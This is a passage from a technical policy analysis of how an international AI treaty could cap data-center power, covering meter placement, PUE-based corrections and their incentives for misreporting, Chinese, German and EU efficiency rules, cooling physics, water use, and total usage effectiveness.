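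Metering is the larger problem. Accelerators generally have built-in power sensors, but the operator controls the software that collects the data, so a rival government would have little reason to trust the readings. An independent reading would need a sensor inside every server. The alternative is to count the accelerators and multiply by their rated power, but the cap would then be a chip limit expressed in megawatts. *Mechanisms* favors tracking chips over searching for data centers, partly because chips are closer to the activity a treaty would regulate.

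### The cost of meters inside the halls

Measuring an IT cap at the UPS outputs would take perhaps 50 to 100 meters at the example site, if each UPS block supplied one or two megawatts. Metering the site's 760 or more racks instead would take about 1,520 meters, because operators commonly give each rack two separate supplies in case one fails. Someone would also have to check the new connection whenever the operator replaced a rack.

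The total can be accurate even with many meters. If each of 760 equal readings had an independent random error of 2%, the errors would mostly cancel, and the sum would be off by only about 0.07%. An error shared by all the meters would not cancel. If one manufacturer's meters all read 2% low, the site could run 2 MW over a 100 MW cap and the measured total would still be under the cap. Inspectors would therefore have to test a sample of the meters against their own instruments, and the parties would have to agree on who makes the meters.

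Inspectors would have to enter the computer halls to install and test the meters, and to look for computers on circuits without a meter. At a colocation site they might need the consent of the tenants as well as the landlord. According to *Mechanisms*, countries could immediately send inspectors into data centers to count chips and set up cameras, so the obstacle to access is mainly political.

Readings from individual racks also reveal more than a site total does. They could show how many racks work on one job, how often jobs fail, and how much of the equipment sits idle. *Mechanisms* says that classifying a chip's work from power readings is probably difficult, but it assumes that the inspected state is trying to deceive the inspector. A foreign intelligence service would have an easier task if it were reading the records of an operator that had no reason to disguise its work.

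European practice suggests that even coarse figures on data centers are sensitive. The European Commission treats each site's return as confidential commercial information and publishes only national and EU totals, plus averages for types or sizes of data center that include at least three sites. Even so, DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked for all reported data to be erased within two years. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek news report on the new regulation, says that the planned sustainability labels would not disclose a site's total electricity use and that sites serving only defense and civil protection are exempt from reporting to the European database. Companies send these annual figures to their own regulators, whereas the United States and China would be giving more detailed ones to a rival. An exemption for defense sites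 would leave out the computers that each side worries about most.

### Sealed meters and readings limited to totals

Sealed meters that both parties have examined would solve part of the trust problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include power meters among the sensors that inspectors could place near AI chips. In their proposal, a secure computer reruns parts of the work an operator has declared and checks whether all the declared work adds up to the total estimated from the sensor readings. Inspectors could add the sensors to existing data centers without replacing chips. But they list the sensors, the tamper-proof server enclosures and the models that link power to workload as unsolved development problems, and they expect such systems to be open to circumvention until there is substantial progress.

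A power cap requires less than this because it needs only a sum of loads, without modeling or rerunning the workload. Accurate electricity meters already exist. The remaining work is on seals, joint inspection of the design, and a secure link from each meter to a device that adds up the readings.

That device could also protect confidentiality by keeping the rack readings private and releasing only the month's highest 15-minute total, or only a statement that the site stayed below its cap. The other government would then learn no more than it would from a substation meter that reported the same way. Both governments would have to be sure that the device had no hidden function, which is easier to check for a simple adding machine than for a computer that reruns AI workloads.

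### Installed power in place of measured power

The parties could also avoid continuous metering by basing the cap on installed power, as the EU does for its threshold. Inspectors would count the servers of each model, multiply by that server model's nominal power, and return when the operator declared a change. This would leave no record of power use over time that could reveal information about training runs. The limit would also hold regardless of how heavily the servers were used.

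However, a cap on measured power can allow more chips than the same cap on installed power. A 70 MW cap on measured accelerator power would permit about 73,000 GB200s running at 960 watts. The same cap on installed power would permit about 58,000, because each would count at its rated 1,200 watts. Chips do more work per watt at the lower wattage, so a cap on measured power gives operators a reason to buy extra accelerators and slow them down. A cap on installed power removes that option, but it counts spare and idle machines as if they were running.

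Many of the EU returns failed the test of full load hours, so the parties to a treaty should not accept installed figures without inspection. They would also need each site to report its highest installed power at any time, because a weighted average would let a site with 100 MW for half the year and 140 MW for the other half report 120 MW. The manufacturer supplies the figure for nominal power, so the parties would probably want to test each chip model themselves.

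The EU's fallback, rated IT load, would require even less access. An engineer could estimate it from electrical drawings and the size of the cooling plant, perhaps without seeing a server. Its weakness is that it depends on the service availability the operator wants. Many data centers have duplicate power and cooling equipment on standby in case of failure. A site with two complete systems, each able to support 100 MW of computers, has a rated IT load of 100 MW if the operator insists on full backup, but could run up to 200 MW without it. A cap would therefore have to count the backup equipment too, which would give operators a reason to build less reliable sites.

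## The case for a facility reading corrected for overhead

A corrected reading is a compromise between a facility cap and an IT cap. Inspectors meter the whole site, then divide the reading by a PUE to estimate the IT load. Arithmetic, engineering practice and the laws that already limit PUE all support this approach.

Suppose a treaty aims to give each site 80 MW of IT load. It could allow for overhead in any of these ways:

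- The operator declares the site's own PUE. A site that declares 1.30 may draw 80 × 1.30 = 104 MW.
- The parties agree on a table of standard PUEs by climate and cooling type. If the table gives 1.20 for liquid-cooled sites in cool regions and 1.35 for air-cooled sites in hot ones, their limits are 96 MW and 108 MW.
- Every site gets the same facility cap and must also stay below a maximum PUE. With a cap of 104 MW and a maximum of 1.30, a site at full draw has at least 80 MW for its computers.

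A maximum PUE limits how far the computing at two sites with the same cap can differ, but it does not convert the meter reading into an IT load.

All of these need PUE figures that both governments accept. China, Germany and the EU have experience setting such figures, and China has some experience checking them.

### PUE limits in China

China's national standard for data center efficiency, GB 40879, dates from October 2021 and took effect in November 2022, according to the Standardization Administration of China's *Maximum allowable values of energy efficiency and energy efficiency grades* (2021). Its approval draft has three grades, with maximum PUEs of 1.20, 1.30 and 1.50, and the last is the legal limit. The draft covers new, renovated and expanded air-cooled data centers, so AI halls with liquid-cooled chips may fall outside it. Operators must count electricity from every source in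 the total, including gas-fired and backup generators.

The *Special Action Plan for the Green and Low-Carbon Development of Data Centers*, which China's planning agency and other national bodies issued in July 2024, sets lower figures for large sites. New and expanded large data centers had until the end of 2025 to reach a PUE of 1.25 or less. The maximum for projects at the national hubs, the regions where the government concentrates new computing, was 1.20. The plan also set a target of less than 1.5 for the national average. For 2030, it aims for the average to reach an internationally advanced level but gives no number.

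Cities can add their own rules. Beijing's *Work Plan for Optimizing Existing Data Centers* (2024–2027) applies a limit of 1.35 to existing sites that use at least 5 million kWh a year, an average load of only about 0.6 MW.

Under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Data Center Energy Efficiency Inspection Manual* (2024), an operator reports a full year of metered data, including the design and measured PUE. A local inspection body reviews the report, visits the site to check the meters and original records, and recalculates the PUE. The manual lets operators choose among three measurement standards, one of which is GB 40879. The manual's forms list meters on the low-voltage side of the transformers, while the GB 40879 draft puts the meter for total electricity before the transformers. The 130 MW example site loses 2 MW in its transformers and switchgear, so the two positions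 would give different totals.

The penalties are less clear. When inspectors find unreasonable energy use, the manual prescribes a written recommendation but no fine. The tougher 2024 action plan calls for strict treatment of unauthorized projects and faked energy savings, and for a study of higher electricity prices for inefficient sites. Uptime Institute's *China* (2025) advises operators to act early to avoid fines.

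Inspections continued in 2026. In August, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) named 17 computing facilities for efficiency inspections. It also listed 94 facilities with more than 800 standard racks each, whose operators had to file self-checks by September 11. Chinese rules define a standard rack as 2.5 kW, so the threshold is about 2 MW. The lists include AI computing centers belonging to Tencent and SenseTime. The notice forbids operators to conceal, forge or alter data, and the commission planned site visits based on the self-checks.

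This is good evidence that a state can set PUE limits and collect the figures from large AI sites, but weaker evidence that the figures are accurate, because neither the manual nor the notice includes inspection results.

### Germany's limits and the EU's proposal

According to Uptime Institute, Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as it stood in November 2025, required existing data centers to reach a PUE of 1.5 by 2027 and 1.3 by 2030, and those commissioned after 2026 to reach 1.2 within two years. These figures may be inexact, because the ceilings Uptime gives for new Chinese sites are each 0.05 higher than those in the official plan. The National Law Review confirmed in 2026 that both Germany and China had minimum standards for new data centers.

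German operators already measure their own energy use for the EU's reporting scheme. According to Uptime's dates, none of the German PUE limits had taken effect by late 2026, so Germany has no record of enforcing them yet.

The EU has no binding PUE limit. Uptime reported a proposal that would require sites commissioned from 2027 to have a design PUE of 1.3 and reach 1.4 in operation within three years, and older sites to reach 1.5 by 2030. In September 2026 the Commission was still asking the public whether minimum standards should cover existing sites. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until December 14 and that a legislative proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027. The 24-month supporting study started in early 2026, so the proposal may come before the study ends. In November,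 Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked draft that makes binding limits look less certain.

| Rule | Maximum PUE | Sites covered | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB 40879 | 1.50 | New, renovated and expanded, air-cooled | November 2022 | In force |
| China, 2024 action plan | 1.25, or 1.20 at national hubs | New and expanded large sites; hub projects | End of 2025 | Deadline passed, inspections continue |
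| Beijing | 1.35 | Existing, at least 5 million kWh a year | 2027 | Online monitoring and subsidies for refits |
| Germany | 1.5, then 1.3 | Existing | 2027, then 2030 | Not yet due |
| Germany | 1.2 | Commissioned after 2026 | Two years after commissioning | Not yet due |
| EU | 1.3 (design), 1.4 (operation) | Commissioned from 2027 | Operating figure within three years | Proposal only |
| EU | 1.5 | Commissioned before 2027 | 2030 | Proposal only |

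### How a correction reverses the incentive

All of these limits give operators a reason to report a low PUE, and regulators look for figures that are too low. A corrected reading would give operators a reason to report a high PUE.

Suppose a site with an allowance of 80 MW of IT load declares a PUE of 1.40. The treaty then lets it draw 80 × 1.40 = 112 MW. If its true PUE is 1.15, it can run 112 / 1.15 = 97 MW of computing equipment, which is 22% over its allowance. The inspector reads 112 MW at the substation, divides by 1.40, and gets exactly 80 MW. With 70% of IT power reaching the accelerators, the extra 17 MW would run about 12,700 GB200s at 960 watts each. In general:

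Actual IT load = permitted IT load × (declared PUE / true PUE)

The same site could pass the tests in the GB 40879 draft. The draft requires the measured PUE to be less than 1.05 times the design value, which catches operators whose sites are less efficient than promised. A site with a design value of 1.40 and a measured value of 1.15 is far below the limit of 1.47. Its only penalty is the lowest grade, because the design value must also qualify for the grade.

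Chinese regulators may have some practice dealing with overstated figures. Beijing pays up to 1,200 yuan for each ton of coal equivalent that a refit saves, so an operator has a reason to exaggerate how inefficient the site was before the work. The action plan's warning about faked savings could cover this. But these cases involve individual projects, while under a corrected reading every site at its cap would gain from reporting a higher PUE.

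Domestic limits on PUE could help if the treaty used the PUE that the operator files with its own regulator. A new large site in China could not declare 1.40 without admitting a breach of the 1.25 ceiling. If it declared 1.25 and its true PUE was 1.15, it could draw 100 MW and run 87 MW of computers, 9% more than its declared PUE implies. At a national hub, where the maximum is 1.20, the excess would be 4%.

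Public PUE figures would make it harder for an operator to report one figure to customers and another to the treaty body. From August 2027, EU operators are due to have labels showing their PUE grade, which they must make available to anyone who asks. If the United States and China had similar labels, each government could check them against the figures the other's operators report to the treaty body.

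This safeguard works only if a government wants its own operators to obey the treaty. A cheating government could accept a high figure for the treaty and waive its domestic ceiling. The safeguard would also be uneven. The National Law Review lists only Germany and China as having minimum standards, so American operators presumably have no national ceiling to hold their declarations down.

### Testing a declared PUE

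Checking a PUE requires measuring the IT load, which a corrected reading is supposed to avoid. But inspectors could measure the load occasionally with temporary meters and leave only the substation meter running all year.

GB 40879 has a method that would suit this. The approval draft lets a site estimate its annual PUE from short tests at outdoor temperatures near 35, 25, 15, 5 and −5°C. At each temperature, the operator records total power and IT power for at least two hours, with readings no more than two minutes apart. During a test the operator may not change the number of servers or switch the cooling system to another mode. The draft then weights the results by the share of the year that the city spends in each temperature range:

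Annual PUE = sum of (weight × total power) / sum of (weight × IT power)

The draft includes test data from a Shanghai data center with about 5 MW of IT load. The ratio of total to IT power was 1.428 on the hottest test day and 1.234 on the coldest. With Shanghai's weights, the annual PUE is 1.346. The ratio was higher at 5°C than at 15°C, although cooler air normally lowers it, so a single day's reading can be misleading.

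The Shanghai figures also show that an operator with spare computers could exceed its allowance every winter, even if it declared its PUE honestly. If this site had an IT allowance of 80 MW and the treaty used its true annual PUE, its facility limit would be 107.7 MW. That would run 87 MW of computers on the coldest test day, 9% over the allowance, but only 75 MW on the hottest. Negotiators could fix this by using a different PUE for each temperature range, since anyone can look up the outdoor temperature.

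An operator could also manipulate a test by running unneeded chillers during its two hours, which would inflate the measured overhead. Inspectors could check the result against the heat that the building's water loop carries away. A fully liquid-cooled site that claimed 80 MW of IT load but ran 97 MW would release more heat than its claimed load could produce. The check is less precise where air removes part of the heat.

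### A standard PUE for each type of site

If a treaty sets each site's PUE from a table, based on location and cooling type, the operator can't inflate it. Inspectors would need only those two facts and the substation reading, and they could confirm much of that from outside.

Using a table of standard PUE values would make the limit too loose at some sites and too tight at others. Suppose a site is meant to run 80 MW of computers and the table gives 1.30 for its type, so its facility limit is 104 MW. With a true PUE of 1.15, it could run 90 MW of computers, 13% more than intended, while a site with the same limit and a true PUE of 1.45 could run only 72 MW. Only the operator of the second site would ask for an exception. Granting exceptions only to inefficient sites would raise the total above what the negotiators intended and bring back the need to test declared figures.

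China's GB 40879 draft is a partial precedent for a climate table. It lists temperature weights for 40 cities and, for other places, uses data from the nearest comparable weather station. Weighting the Shanghai site's test results for Harbin, in the cold northeast, gives an annual PUE of 1.30, and weighting them for Guangzhou, in the hot south, gives 1.36. This calculation assumes the same cooling plant in both cities, although a designer in Harbin would probably choose equipment that made more use of the cold.

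The draft uses the weights only to calculate a site's PUE. The limit of 1.50 is the same in every city, so China has not given hot regions a larger allowance. The weather data are from 1971 to 2003 and would need updating. A treaty table would also need separate values for liquid cooling.

Like a cap on the whole facility, a standard PUE lets the operator keep any gain from better cooling. The main difference is that it gives a larger limit to types of site with more overhead. Negotiations would therefore focus on the table of standard values, and each government would have a reason to argue for high values for the types of site it has most of.

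### A PUE fixed from the design

A treaty could also set each site's limit using its designed PUE, which ISO's PUE standard distinguishes from measured PUE. Inspectors could check the calculation against drawings and equipment specifications, and an operator could not change the result by running extra chillers on a test day.

However, the operator's own engineers produce the figure, and they could use pessimistic assumptions. Negotiators could limit this by making the test in the GB 40879 draft two-sided. The draft already limits the measured PUE to 1.05 times the design value, and the revised test would also require it to be at least 0.95 times that value. A site with a design PUE of 1.40 would then have to measure at least 1.33, which would cut the possible excess in the 80 MW example from 22% to about 5%. The rule would need occasional independent tests of the IT load.

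A design figure also goes out of date. Suppose a site opens with a true PUE of 1.40 and the operator later refits the cooling to reach 1.15. Unless the parties revise the limit, the site can then run the same 97 MW as the site whose operator lied. New chillers or cooling towers would probably be visible in satellite images, but warmer cooling water or better control software could lower the PUE with no visible change. The treaty would need regular tests as well as a duty to report refits.

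Revising the limit removes much of the incentive to refit. At a PUE of 1.15, the site's limit would fall from 112 MW to 92 MW, and its computers would stay at 80 MW. The operator would save on electricity, as under an IT cap, but gain no room for more computers. Negotiators could let operators keep the old limit for a year or two after a refit, which would preserve some reason to invest but let those sites run more than 80 MW of computers during that time.

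### A facility cap with a maximum PUE

When every site has the same facility cap, declaring a higher PUE gains an operator nothing. An inefficient site has a reason to understate its PUE to stay under the maximum. Chinese inspectors already look for this error, so existing methods would need less change than under any other form of correction. Inspectors would need only enough evidence that the PUE was below the maximum, not an exact figure.

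This limits computing better when the maximum PUE is lower. To give every site room for 80 MW of computers, negotiators have to set the facility cap at 80 MW times the maximum PUE. The table assumes that the best sites achieve a PUE of 1.05.

| Maximum PUE | Facility cap | IT load at the maximum PUE | IT load at a PUE of 1.05 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 120 MW | 80 MW | 114 MW | 43% |
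| 1.25 | 100 MW | 80 MW | 95 MW | 19% |
| 1.20 | 96 MW | 80 MW | 91 MW | 14% |

A maximum PUE of 1.50, the limit in GB 40879, would do little to make computing equal. A maximum of 1.20, the ceiling for China's national hubs, would leave a difference smaller than the 22% from the overstated PUE, but many older sites would have to refit or close. A low maximum is therefore easier to apply to a cap on new data centers, whose designers can plan for it, than to a cap that includes existing ones.

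## How cooling method and climate change the overhead

A table of standard PUEs would assign each site a figure based on its climate and cooling type, which works only if those two factors largely determine the site's overhead power. Both matter a great deal, but so does how well the operator runs the plant. PUE can also mislead when a site switches from air to liquid cooling.

### Why removing heat takes electricity

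Accelerators can run at about 80°C, and outdoor air seldom exceeds 40°C even in hot regions. Heat flows from hotter to cooler, so in principle a data center could lose all its heat without compressors. But the heat leaves in stages, and each one uses up part of the temperature difference. In an air-cooled hall, it moves from the chip into a metal heat sink, then into the room's air, then into water in a coil, and finally outdoors. To draw enough heat off the chips, the air entering the servers usually has to be below about 27°C. On a summer afternoon the air outside is warmer than that, so the heat won't flow out by itself.

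A chiller solves this with a compressor. Engineers rate a chiller by its coefficient of performance (COP), which is the heat it moves divided by the electricity it uses. Thermodynamics sets a floor for that electricity:

Minimum compressor power = heat removed × (release temperature − coolant temperature) / coolant temperature

Suppose a chiller has to remove 100 MW of heat and release it at 45°C. If it makes water at 10°C, the compressor needs at least 100 × 35 / 283 = 12.4 MW, where 35 is the temperature gap and 283 is the water temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). If 30°C water is cold enough for the servers, the minimum falls to 100 × 15 / 303 = 5.0 MW. Real chillers need perhaps twice the minimum, but they also use less power when the gap is smaller.

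Fans and pumps use the rest of the cooling power, and moving heat with air takes much more power than moving it with water. A cubic meter of water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as a cubic meter of air for the same rise in temperature. To cool a 120 kW rack with air that warms by 15°C, fans would have to push about 6.7 cubic meters through it every second. Water that warms by 10°C could remove the same heat at less than 3 liters a second. Nvidia, which sells such racks, claims that air would need to be below freezing or move at close to gale speed to cool them. At 6.7 cubic meters a second, air would cross the front of a standard rack at about 5.6 meters per second, well below gale speed, but it would move much faster through the narrow gaps inside the servers.

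Fan power also rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so a fan that runs 20% slower uses about half the power. This is why the few fans left in a liquid-cooled server use so little electricity.

### Dry-bulb and wet-bulb temperature

Dry-bulb temperature is what an ordinary thermometer shows. Wet-bulb temperature is what it shows when a wet cloth covers the bulb and air blows across it. Evaporation cools the cloth, so the reading is lower unless the air is saturated with water. At a dry-bulb temperature of 35°C, the wet-bulb temperature is about 19°C at 20% relative humidity and more than 28°C at 60%.

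Each of these temperatures limits one of the two main ways of releasing heat outdoors. A dry cooler works like a car radiator and can cool water to a few degrees above the dry-bulb temperature. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water and can cool the rest to a few degrees above the wet-bulb temperature. Evaporative cooling therefore helps more in a desert than in an equally hot but humid place.

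Either device allows free cooling whenever the outdoor air can cool the water to the temperature the servers need. The table assumes a dry cooler that can cool water to within 10°C of the outdoor air temperature.

| Water temperature the servers accept | Free cooling works when the outdoor air is at or below |
|---|---|
| 20°C | 10°C |
| 30°C | 20°C |
| 45°C | 35°C |

A site in a warm region would run compressors for most of the year to supply cooling water at 20°C, but only on its hottest afternoons to supply it at 45°C. Servers with liquid-cooled chips can often use such warm water because the cold plates sit directly on the chips and lose little of the temperature difference between chip and water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* uses a 45°C water class in its model of liquid-cooled AI servers.

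Warm-water cooling does not always have a lower overhead than chilled water. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulated a site in Tampa, Florida, hour by hour, with warm water and dry coolers and then with chilled water. In the simulation, the warm-water design had the higher PUE in 785 hours of the year, or 9%, all in cool, dry weather when the IT load was at its minimum of 25%. In those hours, the chilled-water plant's large chiller was at its most efficient, while the warm-water plant used a less efficient chiller for its remaining air-cooled equipment. The difference never exceeded 0.023, so it would hardly matter to a cap. Tampa's humid summers and mild winters also affect the result, and the study did not model other climates.

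### Trading water for electricity

Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat. A site that released 100 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would therefore use about 150 cubic meters of water an hour, or 3.6 million liters a day. In return, it could run its compressors less, or not at all for much of the year.

In *The Water Footprint of Data Center Workloads*, Lei, Lu and colleagues (2024) simulated eight cooling technologies in 19 climate zones. They compared PUE with water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters of water a site consumes per kWh of IT electricity. Sites with water-cooled chillers had lower PUEs but used more water than sites with air-cooled chillers or the simpler room air conditioners common in small data centers. Free cooling and evaporative cooling of the supply air could reduce both electricity and water use, and combining them gave the best results. Within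 each technology, a hot or humid climate and poor operation raised both PUE and WUE.

Warm-water liquid cooling may weaken the trade-off between water and energy use. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) modeled liquid-cooled sites in 589 combinations of climate zone (19 in all) and rack inlet water temperature (20 to 50°C). Dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in 75.6% of them, probably because a dry cooler is sufficient with water this warm and a tower's extra equipment adds no benefit. The median saving in cooling energy, presumably compared with conventional air cooling, was 45.2% for dry systems and 42.8% for evaporative ones, and it generally grew as the water got warmer. Annual water use depended heavily on the outdoor temperature at which the operator switched on the wet mode.

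A facility cap rewards a lower PUE, so it would give operators a reason to cool with water where that still saves power. The water may come from a town with little to spare. Lei and colleagues report that Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, consumed 355 million gallons in 2021, or 29% of the city's total.

Off-site water use complicates the comparison, since many power stations also evaporate water. According to the *Sustainable Data Centers Roadmap* (2025) from ICEF, a Japanese-backed climate innovation forum, a data center supplied by coal or nuclear plants often consumes more water through its electricity than on site. Outsiders would have trouble seeing how an operator has traded water against electricity. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a study funded by Amazon Web Services, compared twenty large operators and found that seven did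 not publish their water usage effectiveness (WUE).

### Air cooling, direct-to-chip cooling and immersion

Most conventional data centers are air-cooled. Fans inside each server draw in cool air and blow it out warm, and larger air handlers cool it again. Air cooling is cheap to install and keeps the servers easy for technicians to reach, but it needs cool supply air and a lot of fan power.

A site with direct-to-chip liquid cooling has two cooling systems, because air still removes part of the heat. The liquid system can run warm and use free cooling for much of the year, while the air system may still need a chiller. The overhead depends on how the heat is split between them, which is one reason two liquid-cooled sites in the same city can have different PUEs.

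Immersion goes further by lowering whole servers into a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, so the servers need no fans. But technicians have to lift a server out and drain it before they can repair it, and the floor has to carry heavy tanks. ISO counts pumps inside a rack as IT equipment, so a treaty would have to settle whether a tank is a rack in order to classify the tank's circulation pump.

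Estimates of PUE for AI sites come mostly from models, since operators rarely publish measurements for AI halls alone. The most recent national estimate is in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), an update of the Berkeley laboratory's work. The report puts the average PUE of American facilities that serve AI equipment at 1.145 in 2024, falling slightly to 1.136 by 2030. Its average for all American data centers in 2024 is much higher, at 1.45. The AI figure is also well below Epoch AI's estimated ratio of 1.30, probably in part because it is an annual average, while Epoch AI allows for overhead at peak operation.

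These estimates do not separate immersion from direct-to-chip cooling. The 2024 report treats both as forms of liquid cooling, along with rear-door heat exchangers, which cool the air as it leaves a rack. The estimates therefore provide little basis for giving immersion its own line in a treaty's PUE table.

### How Berkeley Lab modeled climate

The laboratory's PUE figures come from a physics-based simulation of data centers. The simulation covers 18 combinations of site type and cooling system, with nine different cooling systems. For each combination, the team randomly drew 50 sets of operating assumptions, such as the efficiency of the UPS, fans and pumps and the room temperature settings. They ran every set with hourly weather from 965 American weather stations and calculated the annual average PUE and WUE. To get national averages, they weighted the results by where data centers are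 and which cooling systems they probably use.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that PUE varied with the cooling system but varied more with the type of site. Large cloud and AI sites have efficient electrical equipment, and they tolerate a wide range of temperatures, so they can use free cooling for much of the year. Small server rooms lose more power in the UPS and keep the air within narrower limits. A treaty table that listed only climate and cooling type would miss these differences, although the error would be smaller if the table applied only to large AI sites.

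The model has two weaknesses that matter for a cap. It assumes that cooling systems work as designed, which the laboratory notes is rarely true. For example, it is not uncommon for one air conditioner to humidify a room while another dries it. The laboratory also adjusted the simulation until its output matched the ranges the industry reported, so the model is not an independent check on operators' own figures. Smith and colleagues kept the same method for their 2026 estimates, so the 1.145 average is probably too low for many real sites.

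Lei and colleagues similarly concluded that different combinations of climate, technology and operating practice can produce the same PUE. *The water use of data center workloads* (2025), the later published version of their work, ranked the cooling system and infrastructure efficiency above climate zone among the factors that determine how much water a unit of computing uses. That ranking concerns water, not electricity, but it also suggests that design can matter more than location.

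Survey data are consistent with this. *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) uses Uptime Institute's yearly survey, in which operators give the PUE of their largest data center. Some sites in the Middle East and in Asian countries with difficult climates had PUEs below 1.3. Larger sites were also more likely to have low PUEs, with 67% of those with more than 20 MW of power demand below 1.5, compared with 37% of those under 1 MW. These figures are self-reported, and the respondents cover only about 5% of the world's known data centers.

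Local resources can also matter more than the weather. The Dongjiang Lake data center in Chenzhou, in the hot south of China's Hunan province, cools its servers with lake water. Li and He (2026), in *Lake water tames data center heat*, a report in the state-run newspaper China Daily, give its average annual PUE as under 1.2. The center claims to save more than 25% of the energy that a site with a PUE of 1.5 would use. For the same computers, however, going from 1.5 to 1.2 saves only 20%, and saving 25% would require a PUE of about 1.13. A treaty table with one value for the region would give this site a generous allowance for cooling, even though the lake lets it remove heat using little energy.

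### Server fans and the flaw in PUE

Server fans count as IT load, and liquid cooling removes most of them. Because PUE is total facility energy divided by IT energy, shrinking the IT load can raise PUE even when the site uses less electricity.

Suppose an air-cooled site uses 90 MW for its servers, excluding their fans, 10 MW for the fans and 20 MW for overhead. If the operator converts the site to liquid cooling and keeps the same chips, fan power falls to 2 MW and overhead to 19 MW.

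| | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 90 MW | 90 MW |
| Server fans | 10 MW | 2 MW |
| IT load | 100 MW | 92 MW |
| Overhead | 20 MW | 19 MW |
| Whole-facility draw | 120 MW | 111 MW |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Chips allowed by a 100 MW IT cap | 90 MW | 98 MW |
| Chips allowed by a 120 MW facility cap | 90 MW | 97 MW |

The liquid-cooled site does the same computing with 9 MW less electricity, but its PUE is slightly higher. A maximum PUE of 1.20, the limit for China's national computing hubs, would allow the air-cooled site but not the liquid-cooled one.

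The last two rows weaken the main argument for an IT cap, which is that the cooling method shouldn't affect how much computing a site may run. In this example, switching to liquid cooling gives the operator almost 9% more chip power under an IT cap, slightly more than the 8% it gives under a facility cap. An IT cap removes the advantage of a cool climate and efficient chillers, but not the advantage of having fewer fans.

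The operator could gain just as much under a corrected reading. If the site were allowed 100 MW of IT load and declared its true PUE of 1.21, its facility limit would be about 121 MW, enough for the same 98 MW of chips.

### Total usage effectiveness

Total usage effectiveness (TUE) corrects the flaw by dividing the site's total power by the power that reaches the computing components. Server fans count as overhead. A 2013 conference paper introduced the metric and applied it to Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. ARPA-E (2021), the US agency that funds advanced energy research, published slides that write it as a product:

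TUE = PUE × ITUE

ITUE is the power entering the IT equipment divided by the power that its computing components use. In the example, the air-cooled site has an ITUE of 100 / 90 = 1.11 and a TUE of 1.20 × 1.11 = 1.33. After the conversion, ITUE is 92 / 90 = 1.02 and TUE is 1.23, so TUE falls along with the site's electricity use.

The best-known demonstration is a 2022 analysis by specialists from Nvidia and Vertiv, which sells data center power and cooling equipment. According to Vertiv's *Quantifying data center PUE when introducing liquid cooling*, it was the first major analysis of how liquid cooling affects PUE. The team compared four versions of one data center, from air cooling alone to liquid cooling for 75% of the load. They also raised the temperatures of the supply air, chilled water and liquid coolant across these versions, so the savings did not come from liquid cooling alone.

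Vertiv's *Understanding the limitations of PUE in evaluating liquid cooling efficiency* gives power figures for successive versions of a site's cooling. With air cooling, the site drew 2,562.8 kW, of which 1,860.4 kW was IT load, for a PUE of 1.38. With 61.4% of the load on liquid cooling, total power fell to 2,403.1 kW and IT load to 1,791.1 kW. Raising the liquid share to 68.6% cut total power by another 1.8%, but PUE did not change because IT load fell in proportion. In the fourth version, total power was 10.2% lower than with air cooling, but PUE had improved by only 3.3%.

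Vertiv calculates a TUE of 1.42 for the second version and 1.39 for the third, based on 1,692.5 kW of power supporting computing in both. If the first and last versions also used 1,692.5 kW for computing, TUE fell from 1.51 to about 1.36, in line with the drop in electricity. Vertiv also puts server fans at about 168 kW in the air-cooled version, or 9% of the IT load, so the 10% in the worked example is realistic. It reports that fan power was 80% lower in the last version.

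Based on the same figures, the fully converted site could have run about 8% more computing components under a cap that held the IT load at its original 1,860 kW, and about 11% more under a cap that held the total at 2,563 kW. These results are for one small site, and Vertiv profits from selling liquid cooling, but the arithmetic does not depend on Vertiv's opinion of the technology.

A treaty could avoid the fan problem by capping the power that reaches computing components, the denominator of TUE. Measuring that power directly would require sensors inside every server, which would raise the same trust problems as a cap on accelerators. It would be cheaper to test each server model in a laboratory, record the share of its power that goes to fans at full load, and subtract that share from the reading at the rack. Both governments could repeat the test on a sample server.

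The problem may also shrink without any correction. In the GB200 rack budget from *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, fans use less than 1% of the power. If every capped site used racks like these, fans would hardly affect the comparison. The problem matters mainly while one party still has many air-cooled accelerators and the other has few.

### The annual average and the hottest hour

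Free cooling widens the gap between a site's annual PUE and its peak-hour ratio. A site that relies on dry coolers still needs chillers on the hottest days, unless its equipment can use water warm enough for the dry coolers to supply all year. The chillers are idle in most months, so they add almost nothing to annual PUE, but they draw a lot of power when they run.

A site's total power might be 1.17 times its IT load when the compressors are off and 1.45 times when they are at full power. If the compressors run at full power for about 940 hours a year and are off the rest of the year, the annual PUE at a steady IT load is 1.20. Based on that annual PUE, a 100 MW facility cap would allow 100 / 1.20 = 83 MW of IT load, but in the hottest hour it allows only 100 / 1.45 = 69 MW.

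The operator could install 69 MW of computers and never have to slow them down, but that is 17% less capacity than the annual figure allows. It would probably do better to install 83 MW and limit the chips' power during the hot hours. In this example, the limit would reduce IT electricity use by about 13,500 MWh a year, less than 2% of the total. The percentage of computing lost would be even smaller, because accelerators do more work per watt at lower power. The slowdown might be awkward for a customer-facing service if demand also peaked on summer afternoons.

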